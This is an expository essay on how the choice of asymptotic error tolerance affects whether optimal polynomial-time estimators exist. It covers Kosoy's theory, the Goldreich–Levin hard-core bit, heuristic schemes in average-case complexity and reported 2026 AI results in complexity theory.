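# How the choice of asymptotic error tolerance decides whether ideal bounded reasoners exist

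## What it means for a bounded reasoner to be optimal

A bounded reasoner is a person or program that has to answer questions with limited computation. Classical probability theory leaves this limit out. Its ideal reasoner may lack information about the world, but it draws every consequence of the information it has instantly and without using any computation, which no real reasoner can do. Under a more attainable ideal, a bounded reasoner is optimal if no other reasoner with similar limits does better by more than some error tolerance, which shrinks as the questions get larger or the available computation grows. Whether such a reasoner exists depends largely on how fast the tolerance has to shrink.

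In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian developed an early version of the comparative ideal for artificial agents. They called it bounded optimality, and it requires the best program that a particular machine can run in a particular environment. They considered perfect rationality impossible because computing which action to choose takes time. They also thought it wasn't enough for an agent to reach the right choice eventually, since a chess program that does so may take 10^50 times too long. Bounded optimality ranks whole programs rather than single actions, because no program may be able to meet a requirement on each action. They also defined a weaker, asymptotic version, which they thought might be more robust and tractable. The theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators, developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy, applies a similar idea to estimates.

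### The licence plate

The motivating example in Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, is a bet. Two friends are out walking when a car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate. One of them claims that the number is composite and offers the other odds of 10 to 1. The friend has no special gift for arithmetic, so the offer carries no information. Neither walker can test the number for primality in their head, but a few checks are cheap. By the prime number theorem, the share of primes among numbers near N is about 1/ln N, which here comes to roughly 0.06. The number is odd, which doubles the chance that it is prime. It is not a multiple of 3, which multiplies the chance by 3/2, nor of 5, which multiplies it by 5/4:

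$$0.06 \times 2 \times \tfrac{3}{2} \times \tfrac{5}{4} \approx 22\%$$

(Without rounding to 0.06, the product is 23.7%.) At 10 to 1, the bet breaks even at a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, so the second walker accepts. The walker loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

The loss does not show that 22% was a bad estimate. Classical probability theory allows only 0 or 1 as the probability that 7614829 is prime, because the digits already determine the answer. The walker had all the information but too little time to work the answer out. Trial division by every prime up to 269 finds no factor, and after that much work the same calculation would have put the probability at about 63%. Trying the next prime, 271, would have reduced it to 0, because 271 is a factor. This kind of probability therefore depends on the computing budget as well as the question.

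### From one number to a family of questions

It is hard to say what would make 22% the right estimate for this one number. A program that just prints 0 has no error on 7614829 and is as fast as a program can be. The estimate makes sense only as the output of a method that can be applied to many numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, stresses in its announcement of the theory, *New paper*, that an optimal estimator assigns probabilities to a whole family of questions at once, and that the probability of any one of them depends on the family.

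A distributional estimation problem consists of a function f to be estimated and, for each problem size k, a probability distribution over questions. Questions are strings of bits, and f assigns each a real number within fixed bounds. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 or 0. The quality of an estimate depends on the distribution as well as on f. If most of the plates in town carried products of two large primes, the walker's 22% would be far too high, even though the arithmetic would be the same.

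This pairing comes from average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are on typical inputs rather than the worst ones. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes two conventions. Leonid Levin, who founded the field, put a single distribution on strings of all lengths. Cryptographers usually take a separate distribution for each size, and Bogdanov and Trevisan do the same, partly because a single distribution makes it harder to quantify how hard a problem is. Kosoy's theory also needs separate distributions, because they make an estimator's error a function of k, which is necessary for measuring how fast the error falls.

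Kosoy motivates the definition of an optimal estimator with a small finite model. Someone draws a question x at random and tells the reasoner only a summary m(x), such as a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 3 and 5. The best estimate of f(x) is then the average of f over all the questions that share this summary. It is also the function with the smallest mean squared error among those that depend on x only through m(x). This second description doesn't use conditional probability, so it still makes sense when the restriction changes. Replacing "depends only on m(x)" with "can be computed by a fast algorithm" essentially gives the definition of an optimal estimator.

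### Why squared error

The mean squared error of a probability estimate also goes by the name of Brier score, and it rewards honesty in a precise sense. Suppose that among questions the reasoner cannot tell apart, a share q have the answer yes. Reporting the number p on all of them costs, on average,

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on p, so the expected loss is lowest when p = q. With q = 0.22, the expected loss is about 0.17 for reporting 0.22, 0.22 for reporting 0 (certainly composite) and 0.25 for reporting 1/2.

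By contrast, the average absolute error in the same situation is q + p(1 − 2q). For any q below 1/2 this is smallest at p = 0, so a walker who minimised it would declare the number composite with certainty. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a poorly matched error measure can even make an ignorant forecaster look better than an informed one. In its simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean, while another knew nothing and always answered 0.05. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the ignorant one had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the report that minimises absolute error is the median, which here lay well below the mean.

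Kosoy remarks that squared error is the only scoring rule that works in this way for arbitrary expected values, and not just for probabilities. That is too strong. Leonard Savage proved in 1971, in a theorem that Gneiting restates, that a whole family of measures rewards a report of the mean. Under mild conditions they are exactly the Bregman functions

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x),$$

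where x is the forecast, y the outcome and φ a convex function (strictly convex, if the mean is to be the only best report). Taking φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Up to a constant factor, squared error is the only member of the family that depends on nothing but the difference between forecast and outcome. So there was a choice, though a convenient one: squared error is a squared distance, which lets Kosoy treat an optimal estimator as roughly the nearest point to f among the functions that fast algorithms can compute. It also has a price. An estimator can report a probability of exactly 1 on a question whose answer is no and pay at most 1 for it, so a few such blunders hardly show in the average. A logarithmic score would make each of them infinitely costly. Kosoy mentions that option and sets it aside because it brings difficulties of its own.

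### Time, advice and budget

"Fast" means polynomial time: the running time at size k stays below some fixed polynomial in k. Theorists usually use this as a stand-in for "feasible". Under this definition, the licence plate is no longer a proper example, because primality has a polynomial-time test that an optimal estimator for prime numbers can run. Kosoy acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that a narrower notion of speed, such as the class NC of problems that parallel machines solve very quickly, could make the example fit the theory again.

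Algorithms in the theory may toss coins, and some may use advice. Advice is a short string that depends only on the size parameters and that the algorithm receives without computing it. At size k the string could hold the overall share of questions with the answer yes, but not the answer to the particular question being asked, because the string must be the same for all questions of that size. An algorithm is uniform if it is one program for all sizes and takes no advice. Ordinary software is uniform. Kosoy suggests reading advice as the result of a slow computation carried out beforehand, after which the estimator answers quickly. This reading works only if some computation can produce the string, which the definition does not require. The definition does require the number of coin tosses to be efficiently computable, since otherwise the sequence of those numbers could itself carry information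 and so act as advice.

Allowing more advice enlarges the set of candidates for an optimal estimator, but it also strengthens the competitors that each candidate has to match, so it doesn't simply make optimality easier or harder to achieve.

The walker's estimate depended on how long the walker was willing to divide, while the number on the plate stayed the same. To express this, Kosoy lets a problem have several size parameters, some for the question and others for the resources. Here k is the size of the question, and t is the budget parameter, which sets how much computing time the estimator may use. The distribution over questions depends only on k, but the running time may grow polynomially in both k and t, so raising t allows more computation on the same questions.

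### The inequality and its slack

Let P be a polynomial-time estimator whose outputs stay within fixed bounds. P is optimal for a problem if, for every polynomial-time competitor Q, there is a slack function ε within the error tolerance such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P-f)^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(Q-f)^2\big] + \varepsilon(k)$$

at every size k. The averages run over the questions of size k and over the coin tosses of the algorithms. P and Q work under the same rules on randomness and advice. The error tolerance is the class of functions to which ε may belong, and with a budget parameter ε depends on t as well.

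Without ε, an estimator would be optimal only if it never made an error, and almost none would qualify. Suppose that there are finitely many questions of each size and that a polynomial-time estimator P makes some error at size 17. Let Q be a copy of P with an added table of the correct answers to all questions of size 17. The table is finite, so Q still runs in polynomial time, and it beats P at size 17. The same construction works at any other size where P errs.

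The order of the words "for every competitor there is a slack function" matters for the same reason. Suppose a single slack function ε had to work against all competitors. For each size, some competitor stores a table of answers for that size and has zero error there, so P's error would have to lie below ε at every size. P would then have to be almost exactly right everywhere, and comparing it with other algorithms would be pointless. If ε may depend on the competitor Q, the tables cause no problem. Each competitor stores only finitely many answers, which help it at only finitely many sizes, and ε can be large at those sizes and small afterwards.

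### Three tolerances

We can choose how small the error must eventually become and remain. Three choices recur in the theory, and they differ greatly in scale (logarithms are base 2).

| Error tolerance | Condition on the slack | Example | Example at k = 1,000 | Example at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | $k^d\,\varepsilon(k) \to 0$ for every fixed d | $2^{-\sqrt{k}}$ | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 9 × 10⁻³⁰² |
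| Polynomially small | $\varepsilon(k) \le M/k$ for some constant M | $1/k$ | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Merely vanishing | $\varepsilon(k) \to 0$ | $1/\log\log k$ | about 0.30 | about 0.23 |

On yes-or-no questions, an estimator that always answers 1/2 has a mean squared error of exactly 0.25. With a slack of 0.30 at size 1,000, this estimator would satisfy the inequality even against a competitor that gets everything right. The function 1/log log k drops below 0.25 only after k passes 65,536, and it reaches 0.1 when k has 309 digits. None of the three tolerances guarantees anything at a particular size, since even a negligible function may be large for the first billion values of k. But a negligible function must eventually shrink rapidly, while one that merely vanishes can stay too large to be useful at every size encountered in practice.

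Two of these tolerances have a version with a second parameter. Polynomially small slack can come with an accuracy parameter a that the user sets. The estimator may then take time polynomial in k and a, and its slack must stay below M/(a + 1), so that a user who wants a tenth of the slack pays with a polynomial increase in running time. Merely vanishing slack can hold only on average over budgets. In the version that Kosoy uses most, the requirement is that for some constant M and some polynomial p

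$$\sum_{t=2}^{\infty} \frac{\varepsilon(k,t)}{t\log t} \le M \log\log p(k).$$

The weights 1/(t log t) add up to infinity, though very slowly, so a slack that stayed above some fixed positive level at every budget would break the bound. The slack can still be large at sufficiently rare budgets. For example, it could equal 1 at the budgets 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, squaring each time, and 0 at all others. The weighted sum would then converge even though the slack does not tend to zero. A slack of 1/log log t does tend to zero, but too slowly for the sum to converge, whereas 1/log t falls fast enough. So neither "vanishing at every size" nor "vanishing on average over budgets" implies the other.

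So as not to prove each theorem once per tolerance, Kosoy isolates what the proofs need and calls any suitable class of functions a fall space. Its members are bounded functions of the size parameters with values of zero or more, and the class has to meet three conditions:

1. The sum of two members is a member.
2. Any function (with values of zero or more) that never exceeds a member is itself a member.
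3. For some polynomial h, the function $2^{-h}$ is a member.

The first condition lets a proof make several comparisons, each with its own slack, and add up the losses at the end. Together with the second, it also means that multiplying a slack function by a constant keeps it in the class, so the constants M above can be arbitrarily large. The third ensures that the class contains more than zero. It allows for exponentially small errors, such as the error from using fair coin tosses to imitate a probability of 1/3, and for the competitors' tables of stored answers. Every tolerance described so far is a fall space.

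### Optimal is weaker than perfect

An estimator is perfect if its mean squared error is within the error tolerance of zero. Every perfect estimator is optimal, since no estimator can have an error below zero. For yes-or-no problems, perfect estimators correspond to heuristic algorithms, which Bogdanov and Trevisan define as algorithms that may answer wrongly on a limited share of the inputs of each size. If an algorithm outputs only 0 and 1, its mean squared error is exactly its share of wrong answers. Conversely, rounding an estimator's output at 1/2 turns it into a yes-or-no algorithm. A rounded answer is wrong only if the estimator's squared error was at least 1/4, so the share of wrong answers is at most four times the mean squared error. With negligible tolerance, a perfect estimator is therefore equivalent to a heuristic algorithm that errs on a negligible share of inputs.

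Optimal estimators can be far from perfect, at least if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm inverts it with more than negligible probability. Some such functions have a hard-core bit, which is a yes-or-no fact about the input that no efficient algorithm can predict from the output noticeably better than a coin toss. Kosoy proves that the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator for this bit given the output, even with negligible slack. Its error is 1/4 at every input size. The constant gives no information about the bit, but no polynomial-time estimator can improve on it by more than a negligible amount, so 1/2 is still the estimate a polynomial-time reasoner should give.

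A problem may have no optimal estimator in this sense, because there is no largest polynomial running time. An estimator that takes k² steps may be less accurate than one that takes k³, which may be less accurate than one that takes k⁴, and so on. If each improvement exceeds the tolerance, none of these estimators is optimal. Fewer improvements count under a looser tolerance, and with the averaged tolerance and a little advice, every problem has an optimal estimator. Some problems, however, have no optimal uniform estimator. MIRI gives one possible reason, that a problem may have several incomparable estimators and no way to improve on all of them at once. It lists the general conditions under which optimal uniform estimators exist as an open problem.

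## The case for negligible slack

A stricter tolerance can only reduce the number of problems that have an optimal estimator, so insisting on negligible slack needs a good reason. Cryptographers have one, because an attacker who fails once can try again. They therefore call a cipher secure only if every efficient attacker has a negligible probability of success.

### Repeated attempts

Let ε(k) be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and let the attacker make k³ attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is at most k³ε(k), because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. At k = 1,000 the attacker makes a billion attempts. If ε(k) = 1/k, the bound is 10⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁶, which is too large to limit a probability, and the attacker can expect about a million successes. If ε(k) = 2^(−√k), which is about 3.02 × 10⁻¹⁰ at k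 = 1,000, the bound is about 0.30.

A cipher that may fail 30% of the time is not secure either. The two cases come apart as k grows:

| k | Attempts (k³) | Sum if ε(k) = 1/k | Sum if ε(k) = 2^(−√k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | about 977 |
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | about 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 10⁸ | about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

At k = 100 neither function gives any protection. At 10,000 the attacker facing 2^(−√k) has practically no chance, while the attacker facing 1/k is better off than before. The designer of the cipher could demand 1/k⁵ instead, which is enough against k³ attempts, but k⁶ attempts would defeat that too, and k⁶ is still a polynomial. Negligible functions are exactly the ones that hold up however far this exchange goes. If the attacker makes at most k^c attempts, then for every fixed d

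$$k^d \cdot k^c\,\varepsilon(k) = k^{c+d}\,\varepsilon(k) \to 0,$$

so the total is negligible as well.

The same calculation applies to an estimator's losses. Suppose that an estimator P and a rival Q give probabilities for a long series of yes-or-no questions, each drawn from the problem's distribution, and that the loss on each question is the squared error, which is at most 1. P's expected loss exceeds Q's by at most ε(k) per question, and so by at most k³ε(k) over k³ questions, even if the questions depend on one another. With slack 1/k and k = 1,000, P's expected total loss may exceed Q's by a million, so a walker who uses such an estimator to bet on licence plates could lose heavily to a friend whose method is only slightly better. With slack 2^(−√k), the difference is at most 0.30. Negligible slack also stays negligible after the square roots and divisions by small probabilities that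 arise when a reasoner combines estimates.

### Problems with negligible error

Some problems clearly have an optimal estimator under this tolerance, namely those in the complexity class $\mathrm{Heur}_{\mathrm{neg}}\mathrm{P}$. A yes-or-no problem, paired with a distribution over its questions, belongs to this class if some polynomial-time algorithm answers it with a negligible probability of error.

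A problem in this class may contain very hard questions if they are rare. For example, the input could be a random string of 2k bits, where the answer is yes only if the first k bits are all 0 and the other k encode a logical formula that can be made true by some choice of values for its variables. Nobody has a fast method for deciding whether a formula can be made true. But the first k bits are all 0 with probability 2^(−k), so an algorithm that always answers no is wrong at most that often.

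Every problem in $\mathrm{Heur}_{\mathrm{neg}}\mathrm{P}$ has an optimal estimator, because the algorithm that solves it is a perfect estimator and therefore an optimal one. Even if a larger program calls this algorithm on k³ questions drawn from the problem's distribution, the chance of any wrong answer is still negligible.

Fast algorithms can already solve these problems for nearly all purposes. But the problem of predicting a hard-core bit also has an optimal estimator if one-way functions exist. If only the first kind of problem had one, the idea of an optimal estimator would add nothing to the older idea of a heuristic algorithm. Kosoy's proof for the hard-core bit also explains why cryptographers measure success against negligible functions.

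### A bit that no fast algorithm can predict

Multiplying large primes is the most familiar candidate for a one-way function. Anyone can multiply 271 by 28099 on paper, but recovering the factors from 7614829 by trial division requires testing 58 primes, and trial division is infeasible for numbers of several hundred digits.

Let f be a one-way function that is one-to-one, so that no two inputs give the same output. Someone draws two random strings of k bits, x and r, and publishes f(x) and r but not x. The problem is to find the inner product x·r, which is the sum, modulo 2, of the products of matching bits. If x = 1011 and r = 0110, the products are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1. If r = 1101, they are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the answer is 0. As with the licence plate, the published information fully determines the answer, because f(x) determines x.

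The Goldreich–Levin theorem (1989) states that no efficient algorithm predicts this bit from f(x) and r with a probability more than negligibly above 1/2. The bit is therefore a hard-core bit, or hard-core predicate. The proof turns a good predictor into a method for inverting f.

Suppose first that the predictor is always right. The attacker gives it f(x) and the string 1000…0. The inner product of x with this string is the first bit of x, so the predictor's answer reveals that bit, and k such questions reveal all of x. A predictor that is right 90% of the time for a given x might fail on exactly these strings, so the attacker instead asks about a random string s and then about s with its i-th bit flipped. The two correct answers differ exactly when the i-th bit of x is 1. The predictor answers both correctly at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of s determines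 the bit.

Pairs of questions no longer work when the predictor is right with probability 1/2 + δ for small δ, because the errors in the two answers can combine to make the result wrong more than half the time. In the standard proof, the attacker guesses x·s and asks the predictor only about the flipped string. Guessing m such bits independently would almost never succeed, so the attacker draws only about log m random strings, guesses their inner products with x, and adds the strings bit by bit, modulo 2, in every combination. This yields about m strings, and the guesses determine all their inner products with x, because (s + t)·x = s·x + t·x modulo 2. There are only about m possible sets of guesses, so the attacker can try them all and check each candidate for x by computing f. The combined strings are pairwise independent, which is enough for the majority vote.

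The vote needs on the order of k/δ² strings for each bit of x. With an edge of δ = 1/k, that is k³ strings, or a billion at k = 1,000. This number is polynomial in k, so the attacker inverts f efficiently, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way. With δ = 2^(−√k), the vote needs about 10²² strings per bit at k = 1,000, and the number grows faster than any polynomial in k. An efficient attacker can therefore amplify an inverse-polynomial edge by repetition, but not a negligible one.

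Kosoy then has to get from guesses to squared errors. If the constant 1/2, whose error is 1/4, were not optimal, there would be a polynomial-time rival Q and fixed numbers c > 0 and d such that Q's error was at most 1/4 − c/k^d at infinitely many sizes k. Turn Q into a guesser G that guesses 1 with probability q whenever Q reports q. (A report outside the range from 0 to 1 moves to the nearer end, which only lowers Q's error.) If the true bit is b, then G is wrong with probability |q − b|. A mean never exceeds the corresponding root mean square, so

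$$\Pr[G \text{ is wrong}] = \mathbb{E}\,|q-b| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,(q-b)^2} \le \sqrt{\tfrac14 - \tfrac{c}{k^d}} \le \tfrac12 - \tfrac{c}{k^d}.$$

G would then be right with probability at least 1/2 + c/k^d at infinitely many sizes, which the Goldreich–Levin theorem rules out. (Kosoy's proof also allows for a rounding error of at most 2^(−k), because G can use only fair coin tosses.) So no rival improves on 1/2 by more than a negligible amount. The problem also lies outside $\mathrm{Heur}_{\mathrm{neg}}\mathrm{P}$, since an algorithm with negligible error would beat the constant by almost 1/4.

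A fixed slack of 1/k would be too generous here, because the constant estimate 1/2 could count as optimal for a broken function as well as a secure one. If a guesser is right with probability 1/2 + δ, an estimator can report 1/2 + δ when the guess is 1 and 1/2 − δ when it is 0. Its mean squared error is then 1/4 − δ². With δ = 1/√k, this is exactly 1/k less than the error of the constant 1/2. If no algorithm could do better, the constant would count as optimal under a slack of 1/k. But at k = 1,000 the guesser would be right about 53% of the time, and an attacker could use it to recover x with about a million votes per bit.

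### Which assumption each version needs

The argument has two versions, depending on whether the competing algorithms may use advice. In the uniform version, f only has to resist randomized polynomial-time algorithms without advice, and the constant 1/2 is optimal among such algorithms. In the non-uniform version, f has to resist algorithms with advice of polynomial length, and the constant is optimal among those algorithms too. The non-uniform assumption is stronger, because a function could resist every algorithm without advice but not one that receives the right advice for each size k. Kosoy proves the uniform version and states the non-uniform version without proof, as a straightforward adaptation.

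Both versions require f to be one-to-one. The Goldreich–Levin theorem itself doesn't, but without this condition two inputs with the same output could have different hidden bits, so the question would have no single answer. Kosoy's informal summary assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is less than the formal theorem requires. Commitment schemes, which are digital versions of a sealed envelope, should make this weaker assumption sufficient. Cryptographers can build them from any one-way function so that, except with negligible probability, each commitment is consistent with only one hidden bit.

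### The price of a proof

Kosoy admits that it will often be difficult to construct optimal estimators explicitly, because unless an estimator is perfect, proving it optimal requires proving that no polynomial-time algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, does better.

Such proofs exist for artificial problems. Suppose that a separate coin toss decides the answer for each string of k bits. The 2^k answers have no pattern, and a counting argument shows that, with probability 1, no polynomial-time algorithm improves on the constant 1/2 by more than a negligible amount. But nobody needs to reason about a table of coin tosses. The hidden bit is closer to real questions, because anyone who knows x can compute the answer quickly and prove it to others. This also makes it much harder to prove that the hidden bit is hard to predict. If P = NP, meaning that a fast algorithm can find a solution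 whenever a fast algorithm can check one, then a fast algorithm can recover x from f(x). A proof without assumptions that 1/2 is optimal for the hidden bit would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

Kosoy's two broad existence theorems both use slack that vanishes on average over budgets. Nobody has a comparable theorem for negligible slack, and some problems have no optimal estimator under it. A defender of negligible slack who faces a new problem without a nearly errorless algorithm therefore has no general method for constructing an optimal estimator and no assurance that one exists. Cryptographers work under much the same conditions, proving their systems secure relative to an assumption such as the existence of one-way functions and reusing that assumption in many constructions.

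### Whether one-way functions exist

This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) described five worlds that were all compatible with what complexity theorists could prove, and three of them have no one-way functions. In the first, Algorithmica, P = NP. In Heuristica, NP contains hard questions, but they are hard to find, so typical questions are easy. In Pessiland, hard questions are easy to generate, but nobody can generate them together with their answers. If a process turns random bits into a question and its answer, then without one-way functions a solver can work backwards from the question to random bits that would have produced it, and run the process on those bits to get the answer. The hidden-bit example needs a hard question whose author knows the answer, so it fails in Pessiland even though P ≠ NP there.

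Several famous questions about the limits of computation fell in the autumn of 2026, but the existence of one-way functions was not among them. In October OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that even counts the solutions, with a computer-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the limits of the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm takes time of about

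$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

which is far from polynomial. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the exponent for a million variables would still be about 0.97n. The algorithm also gives nothing new for other hard problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem. One-way functions need only resist polynomial-time attacks, so they could exist whether or not the hypothesis was true.

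In November OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proof shows that circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent of a matrix (the determinant without its minus signs). Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that ordinary computation may be much more powerful than these circuits, and that the proof offers no technique for dealing with it.

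These results matter to the assumption mainly because of the kind of evidence that supports it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft on why people believed various hardness conjectures. One reason was that many people had looked for fast algorithms and found none, which the draft calls "not mathematical evidence". Many attempts to refute the exponential time hypothesis had also failed, yet it was false. The draft gives a better reason to believe P ≠ NP, which is that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Similarly, Impagliazzo notes that Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is, so a method for inverting it would make it possible to invert all the others.

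For this reason, the failure of one candidate is only weak evidence against the general assumption. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, discusses an algorithm from Anthropic that could in theory solve some puzzles that cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, thinks it would take astonishing luck for every current protocol to survive the new AI mathematicians unharmed. Even if both are right about these systems, other one-way functions could remain.

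Experts disagree about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP might come. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November that such a proof felt close for the first time. Aaronson was reacting mainly to OpenAI's proof of a lower bound on the work needed to multiply matrices, and had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow also expressed a strong belief that P ≠ NP but did not expect to see a proof "by man or machine", because nobody has a good approach. Even if Aaronson is right, a proof of P ≠ NP would not rule out Heuristica or Pessiland, so the optimality of the constant 1/2 would remain conditional.

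A proof that P = NP, on the other hand, would invalidate the example. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who says that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. The definition of an optimal estimator covers all polynomial-time algorithms, including impractical ones. An algorithm that recovered x in k¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless to any attacker, but it would run in polynomial time and beat the constant 1/2 by 1/4.

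## The case for polynomially small slack

Negligible error protects someone who may ask any polynomial number of questions. A person who knows the number in advance needs only a weaker guarantee. Suppose that an algorithm takes an error rate δ as an extra input, gets at most a fraction δ of the questions of size k wrong, and runs in time polynomial in k and 1/δ. Someone who plans to ask k³ questions can set δ = 1/(100k³), which keeps the chance of any wrong answer to at most 1%. A smaller δ can make the algorithm much slower. At k = 1,000 this δ is 10⁻¹¹, so an algorithm that takes k/δ steps needs 10¹⁴ steps for each question, compared with a million if one wrong answer in a thousand is acceptable.

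Cryptographers cannot use this arrangement, because an attacker chooses the number of attempts after the designer has fixed the cipher. But it is standard in average-case complexity. Bogdanov and Trevisan call such an algorithm a heuristic scheme. The class HeurP consists of the yes-or-no problems, each paired with a distribution over its questions, that have heuristic schemes. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) still defines its randomized schemes similarly.

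### Wrong answers and missing answers

An older definition allows no wrong answers at all. In 1986 Levin asked when an algorithm that is always right should count as fast on typical questions. A low average running time is too fragile a criterion. Bogdanov and Trevisan give the example of an algorithm that takes k² steps on every string of k bits except one, on which it takes 2^k. Its average is about k² + 1. If another kind of computer needs the square of that number of steps, the average rises above 2^k, although the algorithm is still fast on every string but one. The median is too lenient, since it ignores exponential running times on 30% of the questions. Levin's definition, in an equivalent form, restricts all running times at once. For some polynomial p and some ε > 0, every time limit T must satisfy

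$$\Pr[\text{running time} \ge T] \le \frac{p(k)}{T^{\varepsilon}}.$$

A question may take very long to answer if such questions are correspondingly rare. Squaring all the running times only halves ε. Impagliazzo explains the condition as a contest between a solver and a poser who draws questions at random, hoping to find a hard one. The poser needs at least about T^ε/p(k) draws to find a question that takes the solver T steps, so the poser has at most a polynomial advantage. But the time to pose a question includes the time spent on earlier answers that led to it. If each solution takes twice as long as everything before it, the total triples with every problem, and after 20 problems it is about 3.5 billion times the original.

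An algorithm that meets Levin's condition fails to finish within (p(k)/δ)^(1/ε) steps on at most a fraction δ of the questions. Stopping it at that point and outputting "don't know" gives an errorless heuristic scheme, which never gives a wrong answer and runs in time polynomial in k and 1/δ. Conversely, an algorithm that runs such a scheme with δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on until it gets an answer meets Levin's condition, so both definitions describe the same class, AvgP. Replacing every "don't know" with a guess turns an errorless scheme into a heuristic scheme, so AvgP lies inside HeurP.

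Trial division illustrates the difference, if we suppose that nobody had a fast primality test. Dividing by the 25 primes below 100 finds a factor for about 88% of random 1,000-bit numbers. For the other 12%, an algorithm that must never err has to answer "don't know". After division by every prime up to B, the undecided share is about 0.56/ln B, so getting it down to 1% would require primes up to about 10²⁴. Trial division is not an errorless scheme, because the B needed for an undecided share of δ grows exponentially in 1/δ.

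An algorithm that may err can answer "composite" every time. Only about one in 693 numbers of this size is prime, so it is wrong about 0.14% of the time without doing any division. It is not a heuristic scheme, because running it longer cannot reduce its error rate to 0.01%. Its user also cannot tell which answers are wrong, whereas trial division is never wrong.

It is unclear whether this difference matters for NP as a whole. Impagliazzo asked in 1995 whether all NP problems could be easy on average for algorithms that sometimes err but not for errorless ones. In *Finding Errorless Pessiland in Error-Prone Heuristica*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2022) constructed an oracle (an imaginary source of answers that every algorithm may consult) under which this is the case. A proof that the two notions coincide would therefore need a method that fails when algorithms can consult such an oracle, and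 few known methods do.

### Why the user sets the rate

A fixed error rate such as 1/k would not carry over when one problem is reduced to another. Suppose a reduction turns each question of size k into a question of size m(k) with the same answer. In average-case complexity, to avoid concentrating on rare questions, the reduction must also produce each question at most p(k) times as often as the second problem's own distribution does, for some polynomial p. An algorithm with error rate 1/m(k) on the second problem may then have an error rate as high as p(k)/m(k) on the first, a bound that can exceed 1 and so guarantee nothing. With a scheme, the user can request an error rate of δ/p(k) on the second problem and get δ on the first, with a polynomial increase in running time.

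An algorithm for one problem, bounded halting, with an error rate of at most 1/N on questions of length N is enough to give heuristic schemes for every NP problem with a suitably computable distribution. A bounded halting question consists of a nondeterministic program, an input and a time limit written as a row of 1s, and the task is to decide whether the program accepts the input within the limit. Levin showed that every such NP problem reduces to bounded halting. Bogdanov and Trevisan start with an algorithm that has the 1/N error rate. To answer a short question with error rate δ, they add 1/δ extra 1s to its time limit and run the same algorithm on the longer question. The extra time does not change the answer, because the programs produced by the reductions stop within the original limit. The longer question is exactly as likely among questions of its length as the short one is among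 questions of its own length, and the algorithm fails on less than a share δ of these longer questions.

The range also extends far upwards. Bogdanov and Trevisan report Ryan O'Donnell's theorem that all error rates from an inverse polynomial up to 1/2 − 1/k^0.33 are essentially equivalent as hardness assumptions about NP. If small circuits could answer every NP problem slightly more reliably than a coin toss, they could also answer every one with polynomially small error. The equivalence does not extend down to negligible rates.

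### Neither class contains the other

With a heuristic scheme, the user can set δ = k^(−c) for any fixed c and get a polynomial-time algorithm with that error rate. An algorithm with negligible error, as in $\mathrm{Heur}_{\mathrm{neg}}\mathrm{P}$, is not necessarily better, because its user cannot reduce the error at a given size, and for some problems no algorithm would allow this. Suppose the input is a random string of k bits and the answer is always no, except that the answer for the all-zero string is yes if the k-th computer program eventually halts. Answering no every time is wrong with probability at most 2^(−k), which is negligible. But a heuristic scheme would have to get the all-zero string right once δ fell below 2^(−k), so it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

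HeurP also contains problems outside $\mathrm{Heur}_{\mathrm{neg}}\mathrm{P}$. By the time hierarchy theorem, there is a problem that some algorithm solves in 2^j steps on strings of length j but that no algorithm solves in 2^(j/2) steps. At size k, we choose a length j up to k with probability about 2^(−j), and then a random string of that length. A scheme can solve all strings of length up to log(1/δ), which takes about 1/δ steps each, and answer no to the rest, which come up with probability at most about δ. Suppose an algorithm had negligible error and took k^d steps. Each string of length 3d log k has probability about k^(−6d), so for large k the algorithm would have to get every one of them right. It would then solve strings of length j in 2^(j/3) steps, which is impossible.

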